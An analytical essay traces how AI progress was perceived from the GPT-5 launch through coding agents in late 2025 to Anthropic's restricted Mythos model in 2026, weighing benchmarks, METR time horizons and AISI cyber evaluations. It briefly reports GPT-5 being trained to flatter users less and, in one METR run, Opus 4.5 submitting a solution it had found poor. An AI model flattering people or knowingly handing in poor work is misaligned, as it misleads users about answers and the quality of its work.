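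In February 2025 Altman described a fairly modest plan for GPT-5. He wrote that OpenAI disliked ChatGPT's menu of models as much as its users did, and that GPT-5 would combine the company's existing technology, including o3, in a system. By August the company was promising more. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) announced "a significant leap in intelligence over all our previous models". According to Obsolete, Altman had also said that GPT-5 scared him, and had compared it to having a PhD adviser on any topic.

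In Understanding AI's view, OpenAI did nothing in particular to hype GPT-5, but Fast Company's *You're using ChatGPT all wrong* (2025) describes weeks of hype and a glitzy livestream. The name and the promises probably reinforced each other in raising expectations.

### Launch week

In ChatGPT, GPT-5 consisted of a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for hard ones, and a router that chose between them for each message. It replaced GPT-4o, o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.5 as the default for signed-in users. The router failed for part of launch day, and Altman wrote the next day that "the result was GPT-5 seemed way dumber" (reproduced in Willison, 2025).

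Artificial Analysis (2025), which tests models independently, found that GPT-5 set a new record at its "high" reasoning setting but was only near the level of GPT-4.1 at its "minimal" setting. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), GPT-4.1 scores 137.5 and o3 scores 147.1. A ChatGPT subscriber who had been putting hard questions to o3, and now received a quick answer from GPT-5, could therefore have been moved to a model that scored nearly ten points lower, a loss of about eight months of progress at the pace of the time. This rough estimate assumes that the fast model in ChatGPT was about as good as the minimal setting that OpenAI sold to developers.

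Willison followed the reaction on Reddit's ChatGPT forum, where the biggest complaint was the loss of GPT-4o. MacRumors' *ChatGPT Plus Users Can Keep Using GPT-4o After Complaints About GPT-5* (2025) lists others, including a lack of personality, short replies and usage limits that people reached too quickly.

Some of these complaints were about changes OpenAI had intended. It had trained GPT-5 to flatter less and use fewer emoji, and reported that flattering replies fell from 14.5% to under 6% on prompts designed to provoke them. It also acknowledged that such a change can lower user satisfaction. A day after the launch, Altman said that subscribers to the $20-a-month Plus plan could go back to GPT-4o and that their GPT-5 usage limit would double. OpenAI also promised to make it easier to see which model was answering and to switch reasoning on by hand, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI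 CEO Sam Altman responds to GPT-5 backlash, outlines next steps* (2025).

OpenAI's presentation included mislabelled charts and faulty live demonstrations, according to Interconnects' *GPT-5 and the arc of progress*. Samaa TV's *OpenAI's GPT-5 stumbles, users beg for GPT-4o return* reports that users joked about the "chart crime" in an online question session. The chart errors are not evidence about the model's ability, but they made it easy to mock a product that OpenAI had advertised as having expert-level intelligence.

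Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry's reliance on scaling, called GPT-5 "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming". In *Financial Times* comments quoted by Mowshowitz, he described it as the central icon of the attempt to reach general AI by scaling, and said the attempt had not worked.

### What the tests showed

According to Epoch AI, time horizon grew 36-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 25-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5, both in line with the longer trend. Wildeford had used earlier models to forecast a horizon of 2 hours 54 minutes for GPT-5, with a range of 1.4 to 4.4 hours. METR measured 2 hours 17 minutes, with a range of 1 to 4.5 hours. The 37-minute shortfall is small next to either margin of error.

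Epoch AI also compared the models on individual tests and found dramatic improvements from both GPT-4 and GPT-5, but it acknowledges that this evidence is weaker. To capture "perceived progress", it picked widely cited tests from each period, especially ones on which the older model had scored poorly, which left a lot of room for improvement. The two periods also had different tests. The comparison supports the claim that both models made large gains on the tests of their day, but it can't establish which gain was larger.

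Epoch AI had no scores for the original GPT-4 on three of the tests, so it used later versions, which it expected to understate GPT-5's gain. For two of them, the substitution may have overstated the gain, because Epoch AI used the June 2023 version. That version scores about four points lower on the ECI than the March original, though the margins of error overlap.

Epoch AI also warned about percentage points, though it used them for simplicity. *New Scientist* had written that GPT-5's improvement on many benchmarks was smaller than the leap from GPT-3 to GPT-4. When Obsolete asked the reporter, Alex Wilkins, which benchmarks he meant, he named MMLU and HumanEval. On HumanEval, GPT-3 solved none of the problems, GPT-4 solved 67% and GPT-5 solved 93.4%. The gain fell from 67 points to 26, but only 33 points were left to gain after GPT-4. GPT-4 removed two-thirds of GPT-3's errors and GPT-5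 removed four-fifths of GPT-4's, so the later step is larger by that measure.

### Why frequent releases make small steps

The table gives ECI values from one edition of Epoch AI's index. (Another edition puts GPT-4 at 125.8.)

| Model | Release | ECI | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | – |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.8 | 2.6 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 13.9 |
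| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 4.4 |
| o3-pro | June 2025 | 147.5 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 2.5 |

GPT-5 scored 23.8 points higher than GPT-4 but only 2.5 points higher than o3-pro, the previous record holder. The plausible range for o3-pro's score on the index is 146.0 to 151.3, so even that small lead is uncertain.

Anthropic and Google also set records in these years. Counting theirs, ten models took the lead after GPT-4, the last being GPT-5, and they raised the record by an average of 2.4 points each. GPT-5's gain was almost exactly average. Only o1-mini and o1, in late 2024, raised the record by more than six points.

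The expected size of a step is the pace of progress multiplied by the time since the last record:

expected step = points per year × years since the previous record

Since September 2024 the top ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year. At that rate, the 58 days between o3-pro and GPT-5 would add 2.2 points. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024 and that a model typically holds it for about seven weeks, which at the same rate would add 1.9 points. GPT-4 had led for about a year, and a model that replaced a leader after that long would score 14 points higher. When releases are more frequent, the same yearly progress comes in smaller steps, which are harder to notice.

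Someone who had tried every new model therefore saw a gain of 2.5 points in August 2025, while someone whose last model was GPT-4o saw a gain of about 21 points, or more than a year of progress. But the 21-point figure assumes the "high" reasoning setting, which OpenAI described as the upper bound of what a ChatGPT user might experience. If the router gave the former GPT-4o user the fast model, and it was about as good as GPT-4.1, the gain was only eight or nine points. For a former o3 user whom the router sent to the fast model, the release could be a step backwards.

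### The change in who used reasoning models

On 10 August Altman reported that the share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1% before GPT-5 to 7%, and the share of Plus subscribers from 7% to 24%. Willison concluded that very few people had ever used the old model menu to move up from GPT-4o.

Wildeford puts ChatGPT's weekly users at 700 million, about 98% of them on the free plan, with 10 to 12 million Plus subscribers. If half of each group used ChatGPT on a given day, which is a guess, these percentages mean that more than 20 million additional free users and about a million additional subscribers were getting answers from a reasoning model each day. For most of the free users, the model was probably much better than anything they had tried.

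OpenAI had been offering reasoning models for eleven months, so what changed for these people was access. With the router, they no longer had to learn that "o4-mini" could reason and "4o" could not. ChatGPT had similarly made GPT-3.5 easy to use in 2022. In both cases, a change to the product gave people a capability that OpenAI was already selling.

The reaction to GPT-5 was very different from the reaction to ChatGPT in 2022, when most newcomers had never used a capable chatbot. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, which already handled emails and recipes well and which some users loved. Millions of people had also seen a reasoning model seven months earlier in DeepSeek's free app. After GPT-5 launched, 93% of free users still didn't use reasoning on a given day.

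Altman published the figures only three days after the launch, so people curious about the new model may have inflated them. But OpenAI had said that free users might have to wait a few days for full reasoning, which would have lowered the figure for that group. Altman expected use to grow a lot. Dataconomy's *OpenAI now gives all GPT-5 users more reasoning power* (2025) reports that OpenAI raised its limits on reasoning and warned that this would mean trade-offs in capacity elsewhere.

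### The case for a slowdown

GPT-5's lead over its rivals was small. According to Wildeford, it roughly matched Google's and xAI's best models on GPQA's science questions, did not beat xAI's Grok 4 on the ARC-AGI puzzles, and scored below Claude Opus 4.1 when Epoch AI ran SWE-bench Verified. Daniel Litt, a mathematician who tests models, found no noticeable improvement in mathematical work. Understanding AI noted that no model had brought another big jump in the previous six months, which might mean that the training method behind o1 and o3 was reaching diminishing returns.

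OpenAI had also not scaled up training computation much. Epoch AI estimates that training took 2.1 × 10^25 operations for GPT-4, 3.8 × 10^26 for GPT-4.5 and 6.6 × 10^25 for GPT-5, and labels the last figure speculative. By these estimates, GPT-5 used about three times as much computation as GPT-4 and about a sixth as much as GPT-4.5.

This weakens Marcus's argument as he put it, because a model that wasn't much larger can't show that larger models fail. His argument applies better to GPT-4.5, which used about 18 times GPT-4's computation and gained 11.4 ECI points, less than half of GPT-5's gain. A sceptic could reasonably infer that OpenAI had tried scaling, found that it gained too little and turned to cheaper methods. Altman said that OpenAI could have made another giant model, but it was short of chips and would have disappointed the many people who wanted to use it, so it optimised for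 the cost of running the model instead. Both explanations may be true.

The sceptics' point about usefulness is harder to answer, because people whose questions GPT-4o already answered well gained nothing from higher scores in competition mathematics. Altman made a similar point when he said chatbots were "not going to get much better", although he added that the models were still improving rapidly. METR's trial, published a month before the launch, also found that AI slowed down experienced programmers who believed it was speeding them up.

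Even writers who liked GPT-5 thought it was evidence against the most dramatic forecasts. After OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, some people expected reinforcement learning to produce extremely fast gains during 2025. Wildeford argued that GPT-5 should have leapt ahead if they were right, and it had not. Interconnects likewise said the release severely strained arguments for an exponential takeoff in ability.

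### The replies

Most defenders of GPT-5 granted that it was a small step beyond o3 but objected to the choice of comparison. Obsolete pointed out that people compared GPT-5 with rivals only a few months old, whereas they had compared GPT-4 with much older technology. Dean Ball, whom Mowshowitz quotes, argued that models improved more between April 2024 and April 2025 than between GPT-3 and GPT-4. His claim is hard to test across such different models, but that year's gain on the ECI was 19.5 points, about four-fifths of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The commentator Peter Gostev went back to the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and struggled to find an interesting task it could do.

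Scores also leave out price. Obsolete calculates that a million tokens cost $37.50 on GPT-4 and $3.44 on GPT-5. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 beat o3 while writing 50% to 80% fewer tokens. A company that uses its progress to lower costs will improve its top scores less. Free users benefit from lower costs because OpenAI can afford to give them a better model.

In another reply, a commentator quoted by Mowshowitz suggests that rare failures prevent most uses of AI, so each improvement in reliability opens up more uses than the last, even if it adds less to the scores. This fits the idea of a usefulness threshold, but nobody offered measurements to support it at the time.

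Wildeford called GPT-5 a small step for intelligence and "a giant leap for normal people", because nearly all of ChatGPT's users were on the free plan and now had a faster, simpler and more reliable product. Interconnects predicted that 99% of users would be happy with the upgrade. OpenAI's own tests support part of this view. With web search on, GPT-5's answers to typical ChatGPT prompts were about 45% less likely than GPT-4o's to contain a factual error, which would help even people who never asked a hard question. But "giant leap" best describes the change for the minority who began using reasoning. For the rest, the gain was probably moderate, and some disliked GPT-5's manner enough to want the old model back.

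There is little evidence of what ordinary users thought. The complaints on Reddit came from a vocal, self-selected group, and the optimists were guessing how other people felt. GPT-5 went to the top of LMArena, but Wildeford doubts that typical voters can still tell a good model from a great one. Altman said that API traffic about doubled within 24 hours and later that business demand had doubled, but both claims come from the company, and new customers may have been trying the model out.

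### What Washington concluded

Dave Kasten, an AI safety advocate in Washington who didn't think GPT-5 was a failure, wrote that people who barely used AI were asking him what would happen "now that GPT-5 is a failure". Two days after the launch, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, posted that "the Doomer narratives were wrong" and that apocalyptic predictions of job losses were as overhyped as general AI. The *Financial Times* cited analysts who said that Washington no longer considered general AI a risk and now wanted American chips and models to dominate the world market.

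Obsolete links this mood to policy, noting that the administration's decision to let Nvidia sell its H20 chips to China came shortly after Sacks's post. The link is weak, because Nvidia had already said in July that the government had promised to license those sales, and Trump's August announcement mainly settled the terms. Mowshowitz, who shares Obsolete's alarm, also doubts that GPT-5 caused the policy. Sacks had been talking about market share for months, and the administration had made its deal to supply chips to the United Arab Emirates before the release. Mowshowitz sees GPT-5 as the latest talking point for people who had already decided on their policy.

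The disappointment may still have made that course easier to defend, and some of the reporting exaggerated the disappointment. The *Financial Times* quoted Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy, as saying it made sense for people to focus on applications over abstract ideas like general AI. The newspaper left out his next sentence, in which he said the technology was still advancing very rapidly, and restored it only after he complained in public.

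Daniel Eth, another commentator whom Mowshowitz quotes, thought the story could quickly change from AI hitting a wall to OpenAI losing its lead once another company released a better model. Google's Gemini 3 Pro passed GPT-5 on the ECI by three points that November.

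## Coding agents, November 2025 to spring 2026

While commentators were still arguing about whether AI progress had stalled with GPT-5, many programmers began to say that AI had made a leap in their own field. They meant coding agents, which run a model in a loop with tools so that it can read, write, run and correct code on its own. Anthropic had offered Claude Code since February 2025, and OpenAI's equivalent was Codex, which reused the name of its 2021 programming model. In November 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and on 24 November Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5.

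### What programmers reported

On 4 January Willison (2026) wrote that the new models had tipped across an "invisible capability line". He later explained in *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months* (Willison, 2026) that he had not used Claude Code every day before Opus 4.5 because he had to correct it too often for it to save him time. He wrote that with Opus 4.5 it got most of his daily coding problems right and was clearly faster than working through them himself.

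Andrej Karpathy went further in a February post that Willison reproduced, writing that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since", with "a number of asterisks". Max Woolf, who had been sceptical of coding agents, called Opus 4.5 and its successors an order of magnitude better than models released a few months earlier. The writer Paul Ford, who used to run a software consultancy, estimated in the *New York Times* that he would have paid $25,000 to have his website rebuilt and would have charged $350,000 to convert a friend's data set. He was now doing this kind of work in his spare time on a $200-a-month plan, "when the stars align and my prompts work out".

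These people agree that something changed but disagree about when. Ford noticed it in November and Karpathy in December. Adam Tornhill, a programmer quoted in *November Inflection*, wrote his last code by hand "sometime in late 2025" and did not realise it at the time. Willison's January post and *November Inflection* both name GPT-5.2 as one of the November models, although OpenAI released it in December. Willison's later accounts name GPT-5.1 instead. November became the date of the leap only in hindsight. On the day Opus 4.5 came out, Willison wrote in the title of his post about it that evaluating new models was "increasingly difficult".

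### What the tests recorded

METR's time horizons rose over these months about as much as earlier trends would predict. The table gives horizons in minutes, with confidence intervals, from the comparison METR published in January 2026 when it enlarged its task set.

| Model | Release | Old task suite | New task suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 122 (59–252) | – |
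| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 19 November 2025 | 173 (81–411) | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

On the new suite, Opus 4.5 has 1.5 times the time horizon of GPT-5, which came out 109 days earlier. A seven-month doubling time would also give a factor of 1.5 over that period, while the 89-day doubling time that METR found for models since 2024 would give 2.3. The intervals overlap so much that the two models could have the same horizon. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest.

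The step was bigger for people who used Anthropic's models. Opus 4.5 had 2.4 times the horizon of Sonnet 4.5, which came out eight weeks earlier, while the trend since 2024 on that suite predicts a factor of 1.4. The excess is within METR's usual error, but it may be part of what Claude Code's users noticed. Willison says that the November models had a similar effect on Codex, and an unusually large gain in horizon doesn't explain that. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had only 1.25 times the horizon of GPT-5 after 104 days, well below the same trend.

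The ECI record rose from 150.5 in October to 153.8 in mid-December, according to Epoch AI. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, ten weeks would add 2.7 points, so the gain of 3.3 was ordinary. Epoch AI has found earlier changes of pace, in April 2024 on the ECI and in October 2024 in METR's time horizons. Its data included too little of the period after November 2025 to reveal another change.

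Rival models also scored about the same. The Decoder reported that a new version of Artificial Analysis's index gave GPT-5.2 50 points, Opus 4.5 49 and Gemini 3 Pro 48, yet few programmers credited Gemini with the change. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests repairs to real software, OpenAI reported 77.9% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, compared with 77.2% for Sonnet 4.5, released seven weeks earlier.

Scores did rise on one test, Terminal-Bench 2.0, in which agents work at a computer's command line. In the same announcement, OpenAI reported 58.1% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, 54.2% for Gemini 3 Pro and 42.8% for Sonnet 4.5. The test is closer to everyday coding-agent work than most benchmarks are, and a gain of 15 points in seven weeks is large. But the gain is between different companies' models, and OpenAI chose which scores to announce.

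### Why a steady gain could change habits quickly

An agent's work consists of many steps, so small gains in reliability at each step can add up to a large gain over the whole task. Suppose a task takes 20 steps, every step has to succeed, and each succeeds with the same chance s regardless of the others. The chance of finishing is then

s^20

An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time, independently of the other steps, finishes 36% of 20-step tasks. At 98% it finishes 67%, and at 99% it finishes 82%. A test of single steps would show a rise of only four points from 95% to 99%. Someone who delegates only when the agent finishes at least half its tasks would do the work alone at 95% and hand it over at 98%.

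The same formula connects reliability to the length of task an agent can manage. At 95% reliability per step, an agent's chance of finishing drops to 50% after about 14 steps, at 98% after 34 and at 99% after 69. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the length, so time horizons should rise exponentially at a steady rate if errors halve at regular intervals. Users could therefore change their minds about agents without a sudden jump in capability.

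The assumption that one failed step ruins the task doesn't hold for real agents, which can run their code, read the error message and try again. This is why Willison told a journalist that "programmers have it easy" compared with people who use AI for work that a computer can't check. If an agent that gets 95% of steps right also catches and repairs 60% of its mistakes, its effective rate is 98%, and if it repairs 80% of them, the rate is 99%. An agent could therefore go from finishing a third of its tasks to finishing four-fifths by getting better at catching and repairing its errors, with no change in how often it is right the first time.

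Steps are also not independent, since some tasks are hard throughout. In the extreme case, an agent that gets 95% of steps right makes all its errors in 5% of its tasks and finishes the other 95%. Raising its per-step success rate to 98% then adds three points to its completion rate, compared with 31 if steps were independent.

METR's results allow a rough check of whether an agent's steps are independent. If they were, and longer tasks simply had more steps, an agent's 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon, or 93 minutes for Opus 4.5 on the old suite. METR measured 27 minutes. Success therefore falls more gradually with task length than the formula predicts, and depends more on the particular task. The formula probably exaggerates how sharply a small gain in reliability would change the results.

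The 80% figure also fits poorly with the programmers' account. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 80% horizon, 32 minutes, was slightly longer than Opus 4.5's, so METR found no gain from Opus 4.5 at that success rate. But when Willison (2026) writes in *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes* that agents went from "often-work to mostly-work", he may mean something looser than 80%. A programmer at the keyboard can rescue a half-finished task with one remark, while METR's agents work alone and METR counts an unfinished task as a failure.

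### The harness

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, noticed that the leap he felt in Claude Code came at least weeks after it began using Opus 4.5. In *Claude Code Hits Different*, he wrote that he wouldn't be surprised if a small product change had unlocked "massive real (or perceived) gains in performance". In that case, the harness would explain more of the leap than the model would.

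METR (2026) tested whether the commercial harnesses, Claude Code and Codex, make models more capable. METR normally runs models in simple harnesses such as ReAct and Triframe. In ReAct, the model takes an action, looks at the result and repeats. In Triframe, the model proposes several actions, copies of it rate them, and the harness carries out the highest-rated one. Claude Code and Codex have much longer instructions, which include keeping to-do lists, and each company has tuned its harness for its own models. Claude Code can also start subordinate agents to search code or plan.

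METR ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex on its usual tasks and compared their time horizons with its earlier results from the ReAct and Triframe harnesses. When it recalculated the horizons many times on randomly resampled results, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens, in case the test had cut it short, barely changed the result.

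This counts against the idea that Claude Code made Opus 4.5 able to do much longer tasks by itself. It is weaker evidence of how much Claude Code helps people who use it as intended, because METR ran the agents without a user. In one run, Opus 4.5 wrote a four-step plan, found at the fourth step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. A programmer watching might have told it to start again. GPT-5 in Codex often ended its runs by offering further help to a user who wasn't there. A harness that makes an agent easier to watch and redirect could save people a lot of time without raising the time horizon METR measures.

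METR did not compare Claude Code before and after the weeks Lambert was writing about, so his explanation remains untested. It can't fully explain the improvement, because programmers reported the same improvement in OpenAI's Codex, which a change to Anthropic's product would not have affected. Willison's explanation, which covers both products, is that the two companies spent most of 2025 training their models to write better code, especially inside their own harnesses, using rewards that a computer can check. If he is right, the model and the harness improved together, and it may not make much sense to separate their contributions.

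### The holidays, and what people told each other

The delay that puzzled Lambert may have a simpler cause. *November Inflection* says that the Christmas break gave people who had been too busy with their jobs a couple of weeks to try the new models. Willison says the same in several places. In *2026 in LLMs (so far)*, Willison (2026) calls the November models "incremental improvements" and says that programmers realized over the holidays how much more the agents could now do. The holidays could explain why people felt a leap in late December from models released in November, even without a change to the product.

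Coding agents also suit holidays, when people start projects for fun and nobody else depends on the result. V, the time a success saves, seems enormous for a project they would never have got round to. Willison says he had a short bout of "LLM psychosis" that winter. One of his projects was a version of JavaScript, the language of web pages, written in Python. He later called it buggy, slow and insecure, and said nobody needed it. He has since quietly retired quite a few other projects from the same weeks. His excitement was a poor guide to how much useful software he was producing.

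The break doesn't account for everyone. Willison (2025) quotes Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, as saying on 27 December that he had made 259 sets of code changes in the previous thirty days and that Claude Code had written every line. Most of that month was ordinary working time. Cherny has an interest in the product and knows it unusually well. Activity is also a doubtful measure, since he added 40,000 lines and removed 38,000.

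Programmers also influenced one another. Willison described Woolf's account as "another in the genre" of posts saying that coding agents got good in November, and *November Inflection* quotes Willison. Accounts by people who read each other are much weaker evidence than the same number of independent accounts. Lambert expected enthusiasts to persuade the remaining sceptics by telling them that poor results were a "skill issue". That would help sceptics who were using the tools badly, but it would also discourage people from speaking up if the tools were no use for their work.

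### Developers who noticed nothing

One developer made the second point in a forum discussion of Opus 4.5. They had prepared a specification, an architecture and a step-by-step plan for a note-taking application, then tried to build it from scratch with the model, and noticed "basically no change since August". They suspected that the enthusiasts all worked on a narrow range of tasks, while everyone else blamed themselves and said nothing. The developer added that other people's reports regularly convinced them there had been a leap, until they went back to coding.

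Another developer replied that Opus 4.5 had been a big step up from Sonnet 4.5 on a million-line project. Agents now made 80% to 90% of the developer's code changes, and for the first time this was worth the trouble. When the developer had both models convert about 2,000 lines of tests to another format, Opus cost about as much as Sonnet, finished in a third of the time and made fewer mistakes. The developer still would not leave Opus unsupervised.

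The exchange is the reverse of what Lambert described. He found agents much easier to use on new projects than on large existing ones. Project size may matter less than how precisely something already defines the right answer. When an agent converts old tests, the originals define the answer exactly. Willison's December demonstration, which moved a web-page reader from Python to JavaScript in four and a half hours, also relied on a comprehensive set of existing tests. A note-taking application "to my tastes" has no such tests, so the agent can't tell when it has gone wrong and correct itself. The two developers agreed on this much, and the one who had seen no change planned to try agents on conversion next.

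### What came out of it

Impressions of speed are especially suspect here, because programmers in METR's first trial worked 19% more slowly with AI but believed they were 20% faster. Records of what people did are better evidence, although most measure effort or spending.

Willison points to the public activity of Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, on GitHub, the website where programmers share code. It was light for most of 2025 and picked up strongly in December, January and February. Lütke used an agent called Pi, from neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, which is further evidence against a cause specific to Claude Code. A change he proposed to Liquid, Shopify's software for building web pages, made its main operations 53% faster, according to the change's title, which Willison reproduces. Willison thinks that agents let people whose days are full of interruptions write code again.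 For these people e, the effort of starting, had been very high.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied output more widely and found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% and software releases by 30%. At those rates, each release involves more than twice as much coding activity as before. Someone still has to decide what to build, review it and put it into use, and Lambert noted that there were "a lot of hoops" to getting a feature into a large product. Projects like the ones Willison retired would add to activity without reaching users. A 30% rise in releases is considerable, but smaller than one would expect if agents had gone from not working to working in a single month.

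Revenue grew much faster. Anthropic has said that its run-rate revenue, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year, rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to over $47 billion in May 2026. Spending is better evidence of improvement than praise, and it is hard to believe that customers would have spent so much more on a tool that had not improved. But the figure covers everything Anthropic sells, and an agent uses far more tokens than a chatbot, so bills can rise much faster than the amount of useful work done.

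Willison considered the revenue a turning point in its own right, and dated it to April 2026. Fonseca's *LLM April Inflection Point* quotes him saying that the revenue implications of the November models "started to land" then, with material effects on large companies' budgets. Willison also reported stories of companies surprised by what their staff were spending, though surprise doesn't show that they found the spending worthwhile. He said that audited figures would not be available until Anthropic and OpenAI filed to go public.

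Shares in software companies fell in early 2026. Investors who shared Lambert's view that software was "becoming free" would have had a reason to sell. But expected competition, interest rates or earlier overvaluation could also have lowered prices. Eisfeldt and colleagues could compare more and less exposed companies over a short window around ChatGPT's launch. There is no comparable date for the November models, because even their admirers took weeks to notice them.

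### Agents outside programming

Interest spread beyond programmers in February 2026 with OpenClaw, a "personal AI assistant" that went through several names. Its author made the first commit to its public code repository, when it was still called Warelay, on the day Anthropic released Opus 4.5. By February, according to Willison, it was "taking the world by storm", and Mac Minis were beginning to sell out around Silicon Valley because people were buying them to run it. People soon began calling assistants of this kind "Claws".

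Lambert had pointed out that Claude Code could operate a whole computer and that people were already using it for their email and calendars. OpenClaw was a product for that sort of use, much as ChatGPT had been for plain requests in 2022. Willison's account is a five-minute talk with no count of users, and queues for computers in one region suggest a craze among technology workers more than a change in public opinion.

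### More inflection points

During 2026 Willison named several further inflection points. The table lists them with the evidence he gave.

| When | What changed, in his view | Evidence he gave |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | coding agents became reliable enough for daily work | his own use and that of other programmers |
| April 2026 | revenue began to reflect this | reports of companies' AI bills and of a first profitable quarter for Anthropic |
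| June and July 2026 | given a goal and the right tools, a model could solve a problem by "brute force" | a model that built its own screenshot tool to fix a display fault |
| September and October 2026 | models became good at 3D modelling and could make games that were fun | his own games, and projects he saw at two conferences |
| November 2026 (undecided) | a model could build any software he could clearly describe | eight releases of his own software in three weeks |

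In his November 2026 keynote, Willison counted three inflection points in twelve months and left out April. Counting them all, he had named or considered one about every three months, a period in which the best ECI score was rising by three or four points. In mathematics, an inflection point is where a curve changes the direction in which it bends, and nobody has shown that any of these dates is one. Willison is describing thresholds of reliability at which different kinds of work become worth handing over. Steady progress would be expected to cross one every few months, and someone who tries every new model on many kinds of project would notice most of them.

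The date when AI seems to acquire a skill can depend on a person's own experience, as it did for Willison with game design. On 25 September he reassured a conference that making a game fun still seemed to be a human skill. Claude Opus 5.5, which soon changed his mind, had been available for three days. He later told the model that a strategy game it had built was not fun enough. It spent twelve hours testing and rebalancing the game, which he then found deeply entertaining.

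Many other people were making games by then. GamesRadar's *This Steam Next Fest has over 7,000 games so far* reports that the October festival of game demos on Steam, an online shop, had almost twice as many entries as the June one. According to Webtekno's *Yeni Steam Next Fest Etkinliğinde Yapay Zekâ Patlaması* ("AI explosion at the new Steam Next Fest"), the share labelled as using generative AI rose from 19% to more than 36%. Together, these figures imply that AI-labelled demos made up a little over half of the increase. The label also covers artwork, so it doesn't show how many of these games an agent programmed, and most developers probably began their entries before Opus 5.5 came out. It is also unclear whether the number of good games rose, since GamesRadar's writer thought many entries were clones of existing games, and Webtekno reports that games without AI dominated the top of the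 festival's lists.

The evidence for a jump is stronger for November 2025 than for the later dates. Programmers at different companies, using different agents, described the same change, and Anthropic's revenue rose soon afterwards. The evidence for the later dates comes mainly from one unusually active and candid user. *Real AI inflection points alter system architecture* (O'Shei, 2026) proposes a stricter definition of an inflection point, as a gain that makes developers redesign their systems, for instance by discarding the safeguards they had built around an unreliable model. It suggests counting "which failures quietly stopped happening" but gives no such count. Willison's complaint before Opus 4.5, that he had to correct Claude Code too often, describes a failure of this kind. A log of those corrections from before and after November 2025 would be better evidence than people's memories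 of that winter.

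## Mythos, Astra and models few can use, April to December 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave access to only roughly 50 organisations, under a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their software before attackers had similar tools. The programmers who felt a leap in late 2025 had used the models they praised, but everyone outside Glasswing had to judge Mythos from Anthropic's claims, a few outside tests and the reactions of officials.

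### Alarm without access

Mythos was a general-purpose model, but Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company published a 244-page description of Mythos. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, it had never before published such a document without selling the model.

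On the day of the announcement, the US Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve met the heads of several of Wall Street's largest banks to warn them about Mythos and similar models (Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026)). The government was acting on what Anthropic had told US officials privately beforehand. The Bank of Canada met Canada's major lenders the same week. By 17 April, bne IntelliNews' *Anthropic's Mythos AI model triggers crisis meetings among top global officials* (2026) was describing emergency meetings among finance ministers and central bankers. None of Anthropic's examples specifically involved a financial institution. The closest was a browser attack that would let a hostile website read data from another site, such as the victim's bank.

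Commentators disagreed about whether to take Anthropic's word. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, accepted the case for holding the model back. But a warning that a model is too dangerous to sell also promotes its abilities, and *Against credulous AI hype*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that people should read developers' release documents, including those on Mythos, as advertising aimed at customers and investors.

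The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was one of the few outsiders able to test Mythos. Its first evaluation, reported in Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*, found that Mythos was the first AI system to complete all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company network. The simulated network was small and undefended, and the model started with access to it.

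In June, Anthropic said that its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, and it extended access to about 150 more organisations (Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026)). The figure is Anthropic's own, and it would be more informative alongside a count of the flaws the same partners could have found with an older model.

The public later got a related model, but without the abilities that had caused the alarm. mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*, an unofficial guide, says that Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5.1, on general sale since 1 September, as the same model as the restricted Mythos 5.1 with stronger safeguards. Fable 5.1 declines high-risk cybersecurity requests or passes them to another model. On 6 October, Anthropic opened a three-tier scheme through which security professionals can apply for fewer restrictions (Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*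 (2026)). Ordinary users could therefore judge how well Fable 5.1 wrote or programmed, but not whether the claims that had alarmed the banks were true.

### Near one trend and above another

In May METR estimated Mythos's 50% time horizon at 16 hours or more, and worried posts spread on social media. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus replied that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that METR's chart covers only software tasks. He also pointed to a graph by the writer Ramez Naam that showed Mythos close to the trend on the ECI, a broader measure. The same month, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from the UK's AISI, found Mythos well above the trend in cyber capability.

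AISI estimates the length of cyber task, measured by how long an expert would need, that a model can complete with an 80% success rate. It limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare old and new models. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded both trends. AISI said it could not tell whether their results were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend.

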